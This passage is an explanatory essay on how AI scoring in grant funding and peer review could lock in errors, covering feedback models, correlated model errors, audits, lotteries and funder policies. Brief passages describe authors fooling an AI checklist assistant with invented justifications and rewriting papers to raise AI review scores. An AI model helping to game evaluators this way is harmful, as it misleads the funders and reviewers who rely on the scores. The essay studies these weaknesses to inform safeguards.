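With *k* at 2, topic A's share grows to almost the whole total within four years. If topic A had started at 0.45, topic B would have taken over in the same way. With *k* at 1, topic A's chance initial lead persists but doesn't grow, and with *k* at 0.5 it fades.

The reason is easier to see with odds, meaning A's share divided by B's. The formula raises the odds to the power *k* every year, so with *k* = 2 they go from 1.22 to 1.49, 2.23, 4.98 and 24.8. To reverse the trend, a funder has to favour topic B by a factor larger than the current odds. A factor of 1.5 is enough after one year, but after four years the funder needs about 25.

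Now suppose that B is the better topic and its merit divides A's odds by 1.2 every year. With *k* = 2, topic A's share of the money still grows from 55 per cent and passes 90 per cent in the seventh year. With *k* = 1, topic B overtakes A in the second year and eventually gets nearly all the money. With *k* = 0.5, B's share settles at about 59 per cent. The better topic loses only when *k* is above 1 and it starts too far behind.

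### What raises or lowers k

Strict selection raises *k* because it magnifies small differences in scores. Suppose two topics attract equal numbers of proposals, the scores in each follow a bell curve, and one topic's scores average 0.2 standard deviations higher. That topic receives 54 per cent of the grants when a funder accepts half of all proposals, 59 per cent when it accepts a tenth, and 63 per cent when it accepts one in a hundred. *k* also rises when a judge is trained on its own past selections, and when students and established researchers move into topics that already have money.

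Crowding lowers *k*. Arthur gives the example of hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as suitable dam sites run out. A research topic can run out of easy questions in the same way. Reviewers who value novelty and funders who set money aside for neglected topics also lower *k*.

Nobody seems to have measured *k* for research funding, but physicists have measured something similar for citations. They assume that a paper with *c* citations gains new ones at a rate proportional to *c*^α, where α plays a role like *k*'s. *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review* found an α of about 1. *Stochastic dynamical model of a growing network based on self-exciting point process* (Golosovsky and Solomon, 2012) traced 40,195 physics papers published in a single year and found 1.25 to 1.3. At 1.25, a paper with twice as many citations as another gains new ones about 2.4 times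 as fast. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) gives exponents of 0.8 to 0.9 for networks of scientific collaboration and of film actors.

If *k* were 1.25 in the two-topic example, topic A would take eleven years instead of four to pass 90 per cent. But citations are an imperfect guide to funding. Interest in a paper fades within a few years, which limits its lead, while a topic can keep attracting new projects. Highly cited papers may also keep gaining citations because they are better, so the exponent may reflect quality as well as feedback.

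### Why independent judges help

When funders disagree, unusual work gets more than one chance. Suppose a good but unusual proposal has a 70 per cent chance of rejection by any one funder. If five funders judge it independently, all five will reject it only 17 per cent of the time. If all five rely on the same judge, which always gives the same answer, they will all reject it 70 per cent of the time. With independent judges, some unusual projects go ahead and produce results that can show whether the rejections were mistaken.

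Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that even a more accurate shared judge may not make up for this. In their model, two employers each hire one person, in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. An employer can use its own human ranking or an algorithm's more accurate one, but the algorithm gives both employers the same list. Under fairly general conditions, each employer gains by choosing the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if they had both kept their human rankings.

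The loss comes from the second choice, because an employer using the shared list inherits any mistake in it, whereas one with its own ranking would evaluate the remaining candidates independently.

The effect also appears in an example with two funders and three proposals worth 10, 5 and 0 points. The rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula that makes a ranking less likely the more pairs of proposals it puts in the wrong order. Human panels put the best proposal first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. Two funders using independent panels choose proposals worth an average of 12.42 points in total, while two sharing the algorithm average 12.36. Either funder would do worse if it alone went back to its panel.

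That loss is tiny, and a slightly better algorithm would remove it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounded the loss in one kind of hiring market and concluded that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that results can improve drastically if employers consider one another's choices instead of just following the shared ranking. But these results concern the value of the people hired and leave out how a rejection affects later evidence, which matters more for lock-in. Even a small average loss could fall on the same kind of research every year.

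### How alike AI judges are

Institutions could use different AI models, but this helps only if the models judge differently. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 conference papers, then measured how similar reviews of the same paper were in wording and meaning. The average similarity was 0.882 for the AI reviews and 0.811 for the conference's human reviews. The gap was wider for the weaknesses and questions alone (0.835 against 0.658), so it doesn't come only from similar summaries. Part of it may come from giving both models the same instructions.

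The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.49, far above the 0.15 between AI and human scores and the 0.14 between human reviewers (0.18 across the whole conference). With 60 papers, the true correlation between the models could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.66.

The models may agree because both see something real or because both make the same mistake. A rough calculation can separate the part of their agreement that human reviewers share. GPT-5.1's correlation with a human score was 0.26 and Claude's was 0.12. If the only thing linking AI and human scores is an opinion common to all reviewers, that opinion contributes

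0.26 × 0.12 / 0.14 ≈ 0.22

to the correlation between the models. The other 0.27 comes from something that the models share and people don't. It could be a taste for confident prose, or it could be technical faults that busy reviewers miss.

High agreement can also arise without any shared bias. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether agreement is excessive depends on how much one expects from independent judges. Suppose two judges decide whether to accept or reject papers, and each is correct on 80 per cent of them. If every paper is equally difficult, independent judges will agree on 68 per cent. But if half the papers are so easy that both judges are always correct, and each is independently correct on 60 per cent of the rest, the variation in difficulty raises their agreement to 76 per cent.

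Shared errors are easier to detect when outcomes are known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers later became known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. But some of that correlation reflects events that nobody could predict. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50 per cent chance would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't.

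Classification tasks provide better evidence, since a careful judge can usually find the answer in the text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on about 90.9 per cent of those. Equally accurate but independent judges would have been right about 99.99 per cent of the time when unanimous. Differences in difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall on any of the three datasets. By the same measure, the models were worth about two independent votes and human annotators about four to six. Li, Yu and Li (2026) increased the panel to 32 models in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* and still found only about two effective votes. These tasks involved judging how one short statement relates to another, so the figures for judging research could be quite different.

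### Signs that science is narrowing

If *k* is above 1 in science as a whole, attention should become more concentrated over time. Johan Chu and James Evans looked for this in 2021, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that as a field publishes more papers each year, citations go disproportionately to papers that already have many, and new papers are less likely to become highly cited. They suggest that readers facing too many papers fall back on familiar ones. AI judges can't have caused this, because the data predate them. But AI tools that increase the number of papers could make the concentration worse.

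In a 2026 *Nature* study of 41.3 million natural science papers, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans found that researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Yet AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5 per cent smaller, probably partly because AI is most useful where data are already plentiful. The study examined AI as a research tool, not as a judge, and researchers who adopt AI may differ from others in many ways. Still, an AI judge trained on citations would learn from a record in which researchers doing the narrower kind of work received more citations.

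Language models can also influence what authors cite. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed citation sentences from 1,746 computational linguistics papers and had six models write replacements with real references. The papers were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised the original sentences. The works the models chose generally had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the authors' choices, though the gap was much smaller, and sometimes reversed, for critical citations. If authors accept such suggestions, papers with an early lead will gain citations faster.

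The models' citations were also less often critical of earlier work, at 11 to 17 per cent compared with 19 per cent for the human ones. In passages where the authors had been critical, the models kept the criticism only 35 to 51 per cent of the time. This could slow correction, because readers often learn about a paper's faults from the papers that cite it.

But in the same experiment, Liu and colleagues found a tendency that could broaden attention. Human authors cited themselves or direct collaborators in 7 to 10 per cent of the cases they could trace, while the models cited those same people in less than 2 per cent. This would help famous papers by strangers, but it might also help good work by others outside the author's circle.

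The evidence that attention in science has narrowed is moderately strong, and the evidence that topics have narrowed is weaker. None of this evidence shows that AI judges have narrowed science, although papers did become more alike when Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite them to get better reviews from AI.

### Replication and other checks

Replication can expose work that a judge overrated. Its effect depends on how many claims researchers can check, which You and colleagues express as

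share of claims checked = min(1, *B* / (*R* × *C*)).

*R* is the number of new claims per year, *C* is the number of hours it takes to check one, and *B* is the number of hours available for checking each year. If a field produces 1,000 claims a year that each take ten hours to check, and has 5,000 hours available, it can check half of them. If AI doubles the number of claims but halves the time per check, the field can still check half.

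A check also has to settle the question, so You and colleagues divide the time it takes by how decisive it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If checking a proof takes 200 hours and the result is conclusive, the adjusted time is 200 hours. A repeat experiment that takes 100 hours but is only a quarter as decisive has an adjusted time of 400 hours. This helps explain why errors can last longer in fields with noisy experiments than in mathematics, even though checking a proof may take months.

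A shared test can serve the same purpose for a while. One example, from You and colleagues, is ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures that let computer vision researchers compare methods directly. It worked until scores approached the maximum and researchers began to tune their methods to the test.

Time that AI saves researchers on writing may not go into checking. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) models researchers who divide their time between starting projects and improving existing ones. In the model, when AI speeds up finding projects or preparing papers, each hour becomes more valuable, so researchers move on sooner and develop each paper less thoroughly. When AI speeds up the extra analysis that improves a paper, they do more of it. The model covers researchers' work on their own papers,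 not replication by others.

Even perfect replication would correct only a judge's mistaken approvals, because it can show that a published result is wrong but not that an unfunded project would have succeeded.

### Rival funders and new models

A rival funder can correct the other half by paying for projects that the first rejected. In the two-topic example with *k* = 2, a topic with 10 per cent of the money would fall to about 1 per cent the next year. If a rival kept it at 10 per cent, the topic would keep producing results that the main funder could notice, though the balance would not be restored. The protection is much weaker if both funders use the same model, or different models trained on the same records.

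Replacing an AI judge with a newer one can remove errors caused by weak ability, such as trouble following a paper's mathematics. A preference learned from citation data is more persistent, because the next judge may learn it from the same citations.

Changing the mix of models can help too. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members of each. This raised their measure of diversity by 25 to 56 per cent and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The new members were individually less accurate, but they repeated fewer of the other models' mistakes.

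Better evidence doesn't always lead to a better measure, because those who gain from the old one may defend it, as Australian universities did with publication counts.

### Results that prove themselves in use

Some results succeed whatever reviewers think of them. If a new battery stores twice as much energy, manufacturers will want it even if an AI judge gave the original proposal a low score. The biochemist Katalin Karikó repeatedly failed to win grants for work on messenger RNA in the 1990s. That work later contributed to widely used COVID-19 vaccines, and Karikó shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2023.

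Such stories are encouraging, but they come only from research that somebody managed to continue. If Karikó had given up, no one could have counted the rejections as mistakes. Practical success is also a slow test, and it hardly applies to much of history or pure mathematics. It works best where a small team can cheaply build and demonstrate something, and worst where the first useful result needs a large grant.

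## Ways to use AI scores without fixing their errors in place

The argument for lock-in depends on all four of its premises, so weakening any one of them reduces the risk. Most proposed remedies target a single premise, and nearly all take reviewers' time or reduce accuracy somewhat.

### Checking claims instead of predicting scores

To reduce reliance on surface features, You and colleagues propose "verification-first" review, in which AI tests a paper's claims and people weigh the results. Suppose a paper reports a gain of 0.5 per cent on ImageNet. An AI trained to imitate reviewers might praise the paper's novelty and complain about missing citations. A verification tool would rerun the experiment with different random starting values to see whether the gain survives. You and colleagues suggest four kinds of check:

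- A claim–evidence map links each main claim to the result that supports it.
- A smoke test runs the code to catch common faults, such as test data that leaked into the training data.
- A variance audit repeats an experiment and reports how much the results differ.
- A stress test tries altered or harder data, or looks for counterexamples to a theoretical claim.

One objection to having AI judges imitate reviewers' scores is that those scores come from the same overloaded process that needs help, so even a perfect copy would have the reviewers' blind spots.

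The method needs a lot of checking to work well. If the errors in unchecked scores vary as much as merit does, a conference must fully check about 77 per cent of its papers to get a correlation of 0.9 between score and merit, according to a corrected version of You and colleagues' formula. To make the load manageable, they suggest a quick first stage that confirms a paper's claims correspond to code, data or proofs. Each paper's authors would also name one main claim and explain how to verify it.

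Baumann and colleagues cite false positive rates as high as 35 per cent for AI error detection. Authors checking their own drafts can tolerate that, but a committee probably can't. At NeurIPS 2024, authors could fool an AI checklist assistant with made-up justifications. A tool that runs a paper's code is harder to fool than one that reads the author's description of it.

Verification also covers only part of merit, since it can show that a result holds but not that anyone needed it. A grant proposal has no results yet, so a tool could check the preliminary data and the budget but not whether the project will work. If a conference rewards papers for being easy to check, it will favour research that comes with code over fields such as archival history.

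### Two conditions for automation

Baumann and colleagues say any automated reviewer must preserve the diversity of expert opinion and must not let authors raise their scores without improving the science. The researchers argue that current systems fail both conditions, and that even a system that met them would leave open who is accountable for its mistakes.

As part of their evidence on diversity, they measured how similar reviews of different papers were in wording and meaning. Similarity averaged 0.470 for human reviews, 0.553 for Claude's and 0.646 for GPT-5.1's. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7 per cent of the papers, while the most common human phrases appeared in fewer than 1 per cent. The test compares one model with many people, and any one person who reviewed 60 papers would repeat themselves too. But a conference that used one model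 for all its reviews would also be replacing many people with one model. Among the real ICLR 2026 reviews, where many people had presumably used various models and prompts, the gap in similarity between AI and human reviews was much smaller (0.486 against 0.467).

The conditions are sensible but incomplete, because Baumann and colleagues don't say how much diversity is enough or how large a gain from rewriting is too large. Diversity alone doesn't show that reviewing is good, since reviewers who picked scores at random would also be diverse. The study also didn't give the rewritten papers to human reviewers, who might have raised their scores too. A usable standard would need figures for how diverse human reviews are and how much rewriting raises human reviewers' scores.

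### Finding good proposals among the rejects

A funder also rarely learns which good proposals its AI judge rejected. Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, could count these errors because a committee had already judged all 959 proposals to an Indian funding programme and selected 323 for the next stage. The researchers then had a language model and a simple keyword method decide, from each proposal's objectives, whether it fitted the call.

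| | Keyword method | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals kept | 370 | 244 |
| Kept, but rejected by the committee | 115 | 96 |
| Selected by the committee, but missed | 68 | 175 |

The language model missed more than half of the proposals the committee wanted, partly because it kept fewer proposals overall. It was also less accurate about those it kept. The committee had selected 61 per cent of them, compared with 69 per cent of those the keyword method kept. The researchers had added strict rules that excluded any proposal with certain out-of-scope phrases, and they did not set out to compare models, so the result is weak evidence of what the best systems could do. Their main point, which holds for any screening tool, is that a good proposal the tool removes is lost, whereas a weak one it lets through takes up some reviewers' time.

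The "la Caixa" Foundation tested its screening system before relying on it. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 trial in which the system ran alongside normal review without affecting it. The system flagged 116 of 546 proposals, and two human reviewers cleared 30 of those. The other 86 would have been rejected, but normal review went ahead and funded one of them. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook for research funders, reports that the foundation funds 25 to 33 proposals per call. Removing 86 at random would have lost about four or five funded proposals, so the system did better than chance.

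The winner the AI would have screened out was very different from the projects that usually succeed. The developers had warned that the AI might flag unusually innovative proposals and that human reviewers would have to rescue them. In this case both reviewers agreed with the AI. None of the 30 proposals they rescued reached the final panel. In 2023, the first year of real use, reviewers rescued 35 of 98 flagged proposals, and one reached the panel but did not win. The human check saved no winner in those two years, which is a reason not to treat human approval as proof that the screening is safe. The check also took reviewers' time. If each flagged proposal got two quick assessments and each proposal in full review gets three expert reviews, the foundation made 196 quick assessments in 2023 to avoid 189 full reviews.

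Its plan for retraining is more worrying. The foundation updates the models every year, and the developers describe using the system's rejections as examples of weak proposals, although these proposals never received a review score. Human experts are supposed to curate the data, but if they miss an error, as they did in the trial, the next model will be trained to treat the rejected proposal as weak.

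### A random audit of 500 rejections

A trial like the foundation's covers only one year, and the judge or the applicants may change afterwards. Funders can keep measuring the judge's errors with random audits. Suppose an AI judge rejects 500 proposals. The funder picks 50 of them at random and sends them to full review, mixed in with proposals the AI passed so that reviewers don't know which ones it rejected. The reviewers find five of the 50 fundable.

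The best estimate is that 10 per cent of the rejected proposals, or 50, were fundable. With a sample this small, the true figure could be quite different. A standard formula for the 95 per cent interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the sample, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here *p* is 0.1, *n* is 50 and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from about 4 to 21 per cent, or roughly 22 to 107 of the 500 proposals. If the judge passed another 100 fundable proposals, it rejected between 18 and 52 per cent of all the fundable ones. The funder now knows that the judge is rejecting fundable proposals, but has only a rough estimate of how many. After four similar rounds, with 20 fundable proposals among 200 audited, the interval would narrow to about 7 to 15 per cent. Finding none in the first 50 wouldn't prove that the judge is safe, since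 up to 7 per cent of its rejections could still be fundable.

With three reviewers per proposal, the cut saves 1,500 reviews and the audit uses 150 of them. But reviewers' errors can distort the audit. If reviewers wrongly approve one weak proposal in ten, an audit of 50 weak proposals will label about five fundable even if the AI made no mistakes. A second, independent panel should therefore review any proposals the audit labels fundable. Reviewers may also share the AI's preferences, and then the only remedy is to fund some of the rejected projects and see what they produce.

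Audits can also repair the training data. One in ten rejected proposals was audited, so developers can give each audited proposal ten times the normal weight. The next judge would then learn from the equivalent of 50 fundable proposals that the old one had rejected. Developers should leave out the proposals nobody reviewed.

You and colleagues also recommend random audits of accepted papers, mainly as a deterrent. They would publish the findings as additions to the paper and keep the process "corrective rather than punitive". That is kinder to authors who make honest mistakes, but the penalty may be too small to deter anyone. If a conference audits 5 per cent of papers, an author gains on average by exaggerating a claim unless the penalty for being caught is at least 19 times the gain.

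### What lotteries change

A partial lottery helps keep scoring errors from persisting by giving proposals near the funding line a chance regardless of small differences in score. Typically, a funder accepts the best proposals, rejects the weakest and draws lots among the rest. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing this in 2013 and the Swiss National Science Foundation in 2019, and surveys have found that most PhD-level scientists support the idea. The British Academy also uses a partial lottery.

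Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) show in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* that these lotteries still depend heavily on small differences in score. In their example, eight proposals compete for two awards. One wins outright, and two others each have a 50 per cent chance of the second award. If one reviewer adds a point to a fourth proposal, it joins the draw, and each of the three has a one-in-three chance. In data from ICLR, NeurIPS and the Swiss foundation, changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

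Their alternative makes the chance rise steadily with the score:

chance = *w* × score + *b*, limited to between 0 and 1.

The funder picks the slope *w* and then sets *b* so that the chances add up to the number of awards. Suppose four proposals score 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 and there are two awards. With *w* = 2 and *b* = −0.6, their chances are 0, 20, 80 and 100 per cent. If the second proposal's score rises to 0.5, *b* falls to −0.7 and the middle two chances move by only 10 percentage points each, to 30 and 70 per cent.

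Goldberg and colleagues tested whether lotteries are stable, not whether they lead to better research. Lotteries also do little to correct a biased score. In the earlier example of two topics whose average scores differ by 0.2 standard deviations, the favoured topic gets 59 per cent of the grants when a funder picks the top tenth of proposals, and 57 per cent when it draws lots among the top fifth. If scores have a correlation of 0.5 with merit, the lottery also lowers the winners' average merit from 0.88 to 0.70 standard deviations above the mean. The loss is much smaller where scores hardly distinguish among the best proposals, which is what Fang and colleagues found at the NIH. If an AI screens proposals before the draw, the lottery can't help the ones it removed.

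A lottery also lets a funder measure what its money achieved, which may matter more here and can't be done with ordinary funding records. Winners and losers of the same draw differ only by luck, so the funder can follow both groups and compare their results.

The "la Caixa" Foundation has decided against lotteries for now. About 30 per cent of the proposals that reach its reviewers are still immature, so it feared that a draw straight after screening would fund some poor projects. It also ruled out a draw after peer review because interviews often change the ranking.

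### More reviewers and less similar judges

Using several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. The foundation's system flags a proposal only when three language models all put it in the bottom class, which is a sensible precaution against wrong rejections. In the 2022 trial, 216 proposals had at least one flag and 116 had all three. If the models had been independent, all three would have flagged only about 15. Some of that agreement must be because the proposals really were weak. But two of the three were versions of the same model, and all three were trained on the same past scores, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be.

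Distributed peer review adds human reviewers instead. Each applicant in a call reviews some of the others' proposals, so the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications. If 100 applicants each review eight proposals, every proposal can get eight reviews. If any two reviewers agree as weakly as those in Yusuf's British data (0.24), the average of eight scores has a correlation of about 0.85 with the opinion reviewers share, compared with 0.70 for the average of three. UKRI calls its trials of the method promising and plans to use it more. Applicants are judging their rivals, which is an obvious weakness. They may also have a chatbot do their reviews, and if many use the same one, the funder is relying on a single judge again without knowing it.

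Some good projects can't compete under any of these systems, because the data or partnerships they need don't exist yet. Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants for these projects, judged by how much uncertainty the work would resolve. The grants would help researchers on neglected topics produce the evidence that reviewers ask for. This is still only a proposal, and the grants would need a source of funding.

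### Secrecy, change and the right to object

Replacing an AI judge regularly stops any one set of preferences from deciding funding for decades. It also makes gaming harder, because applicants who don't know the model or the prompt can't test drafts on it, and tricks that worked last year may fail this year. Thelwall (2025), in *Responsible Uses of Large Language Models for Research Evaluation*, expects that authors will mostly waste their time trying to write for AI scores, partly because there are many models and they keep changing. That may be too optimistic, since the rewrites in Baumann and colleagues' experiment also raised scores from another company's model.

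If the scoring method is secret, a rejected applicant can't show that a score was wrong. Times Higher Education reported that the CRANE applicants got their second review after a public backlash, which is a poor substitute for an appeal process. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues think applicants should be able to contest an AI-assisted removal. Ordinary peer review offers no such right, but they think one is needed here because the human check is shallow and reviewers have a reason to agree with the AI. They also cite European data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

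Frequent changes of model are also hard on the people being judged. Thelwall imagines a researcher who has 20 excellent papers according to one model but only five according to next year's. One possible remedy is to leave a score unchanged once it has been given, though this also preserves the old model's mistakes. Another is to use only averages over many papers.

Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish their prompts and model versions so that outsiders can audit them. If conferences published these details in advance, every author could test drafts on the AI judge before submitting. A funder could instead publish the criteria beforehand, release the prompt and model version after the deadline, and keep a working copy of the model for appeals. This would work if the funder runs the model itself, but it would be harder with a commercial model that its maker may withdraw.

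### Rules for metrics and plans for AI

Researchers wrote rules against the misuse of citation counts long before AI scoring. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) opposes judging an article by the journal that published it. The Leiden Manifesto of 2015 sets out ten principles for using research metrics. The institutions in the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) have agreed to base assessment mainly on qualitative judgement. The table compares these with more recent advice and plans for AI.

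| Source of the rules | Main demand | Consequence for an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Judge the article, not the journal | Counts against a judge trained to predict journal tiers |
| Leiden Manifesto | Numbers support experts, and people can check the data about them | Most large models are too opaque to comply fully |
| CoARA | Peer review stays central | Scores may inform reviewers but not replace them |
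| Thelwall | Match the prompt to the purpose, and allow for cost and changing scores | A score is not direct evidence of a contribution to science |
| Newman-Griffis and colleagues | Keep people in the loop and test tools in trials | AI may help to prioritise applications |
| UKRI | Keep human judgement central | Testing starts with past applications |

The Leiden Manifesto asks assessors to protect excellent research of local relevance. Thelwall notes that AI scores have an advantage over citation counts here, because assessors can name local goals in the prompt. The model may not follow that instruction, however.

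All six favour human judgement, but that alone would not have saved the winner in the "la Caixa" trial. The Leiden Manifesto comes closest to addressing lock-in, because it tells assessors to consider how indicators change the research system and to review them regularly. None of its ten principles, the ten recommendations in the funders' handbook or UKRI's eight measures calls for random audits of rejected work.

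Proposed trials could also miss the most important errors. Newman-Griffis and colleagues suggest assigning applications at random to manual or AI-assisted prioritising, then comparing the final awards and the time saved. But this comparison wouldn't show which good applications the AI had ranked too low. UKRI will compare AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. This is a safe first step, but a disagreement won't show which was right, and perfect agreement could mean the AI has learned the panels' biases.

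UKRI's other measures also have risks. It will make more use of limits on how many applications a university may submit. Salmon cites an earlier review that warned that letting universities do the selecting could add bias or lead to poorer decisions. Good ideas that a university turns down internally would be even harder to trace than those an AI rejects, because the funder never receives them. UKRI is also testing rejection by its own staff before expert review, and the case for random audits is just as strong there.

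A longer-term plan is to stop relying on a single score. Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026) reports that the UK Metascience Unit, which studies how research is run, wants a validated "basket of indicators". The unit's earlier work covered novelty, and it hopes to add rigour and impact. With separate scores, a funder could see when a proposal is original but risky. But if the funder adds the scores up with fixed weights, applicants will have a single target again.

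### The case for using AI more widely

Every safeguard takes time, and the human system it protects is already slow and unreliable. Applicants can wait many months for a decision, which is especially bad for urgent research. Based on estimates from the British grant data, a single human reviewer who discarded half the proposals would lose about one in six of the best ones.

The same data support Yusuf's moderate suggestion of replacing one of three human reviewers with AI. If we define merit as the opinion reviewers share, the average of three human scores correlates with it at 0.70. Two people and the AI would reach about 0.66, and two people alone 0.62. Even with a model well behind today's best, the funder would save a third of its reviewers' work and lose only a little accuracy. The funder would still need audits, because the same AI would score every proposal.

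You et al. go further and argue that conferences have to use AI because human reviewers alone can't keep up with the growing number of claims. This is a good argument for using AI to check claims, but it doesn't justify letting AI scores decide who gets funded.

Bans are also difficult to enforce. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had some reviewers agree not to use language models, then hid watermarks in the papers to detect those who used them anyway. Baumann and colleagues report that ICML flagged about 1 per cent of all reviews and rejected 497 papers, around 2 per cent of submissions, as a result. The method presumably caught only careless reviewers, since anyone who retyped a paper's main points into a chatbot would have avoided detection.

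Conferences can learn more from open experiments than from bans that reviewers quietly ignore. At ICLR 2025, an AI tool commented on reviewers' drafts, and 27 per cent of those who received its feedback revised their reviews. NeurIPS 2026 is randomly assigning volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with free use of a language model, or with a structured assistant. Senior committee members then rate the reviews without knowing which group they came from. EMNLP 2026 shows AI reviews only to authors, after they have replied to the human reviews, so the AI has no influence on decisions. These trials can show whether AI improves reviews, but finding out whether it helps a committee choose better papers would require following both accepted and rejected papers for years.
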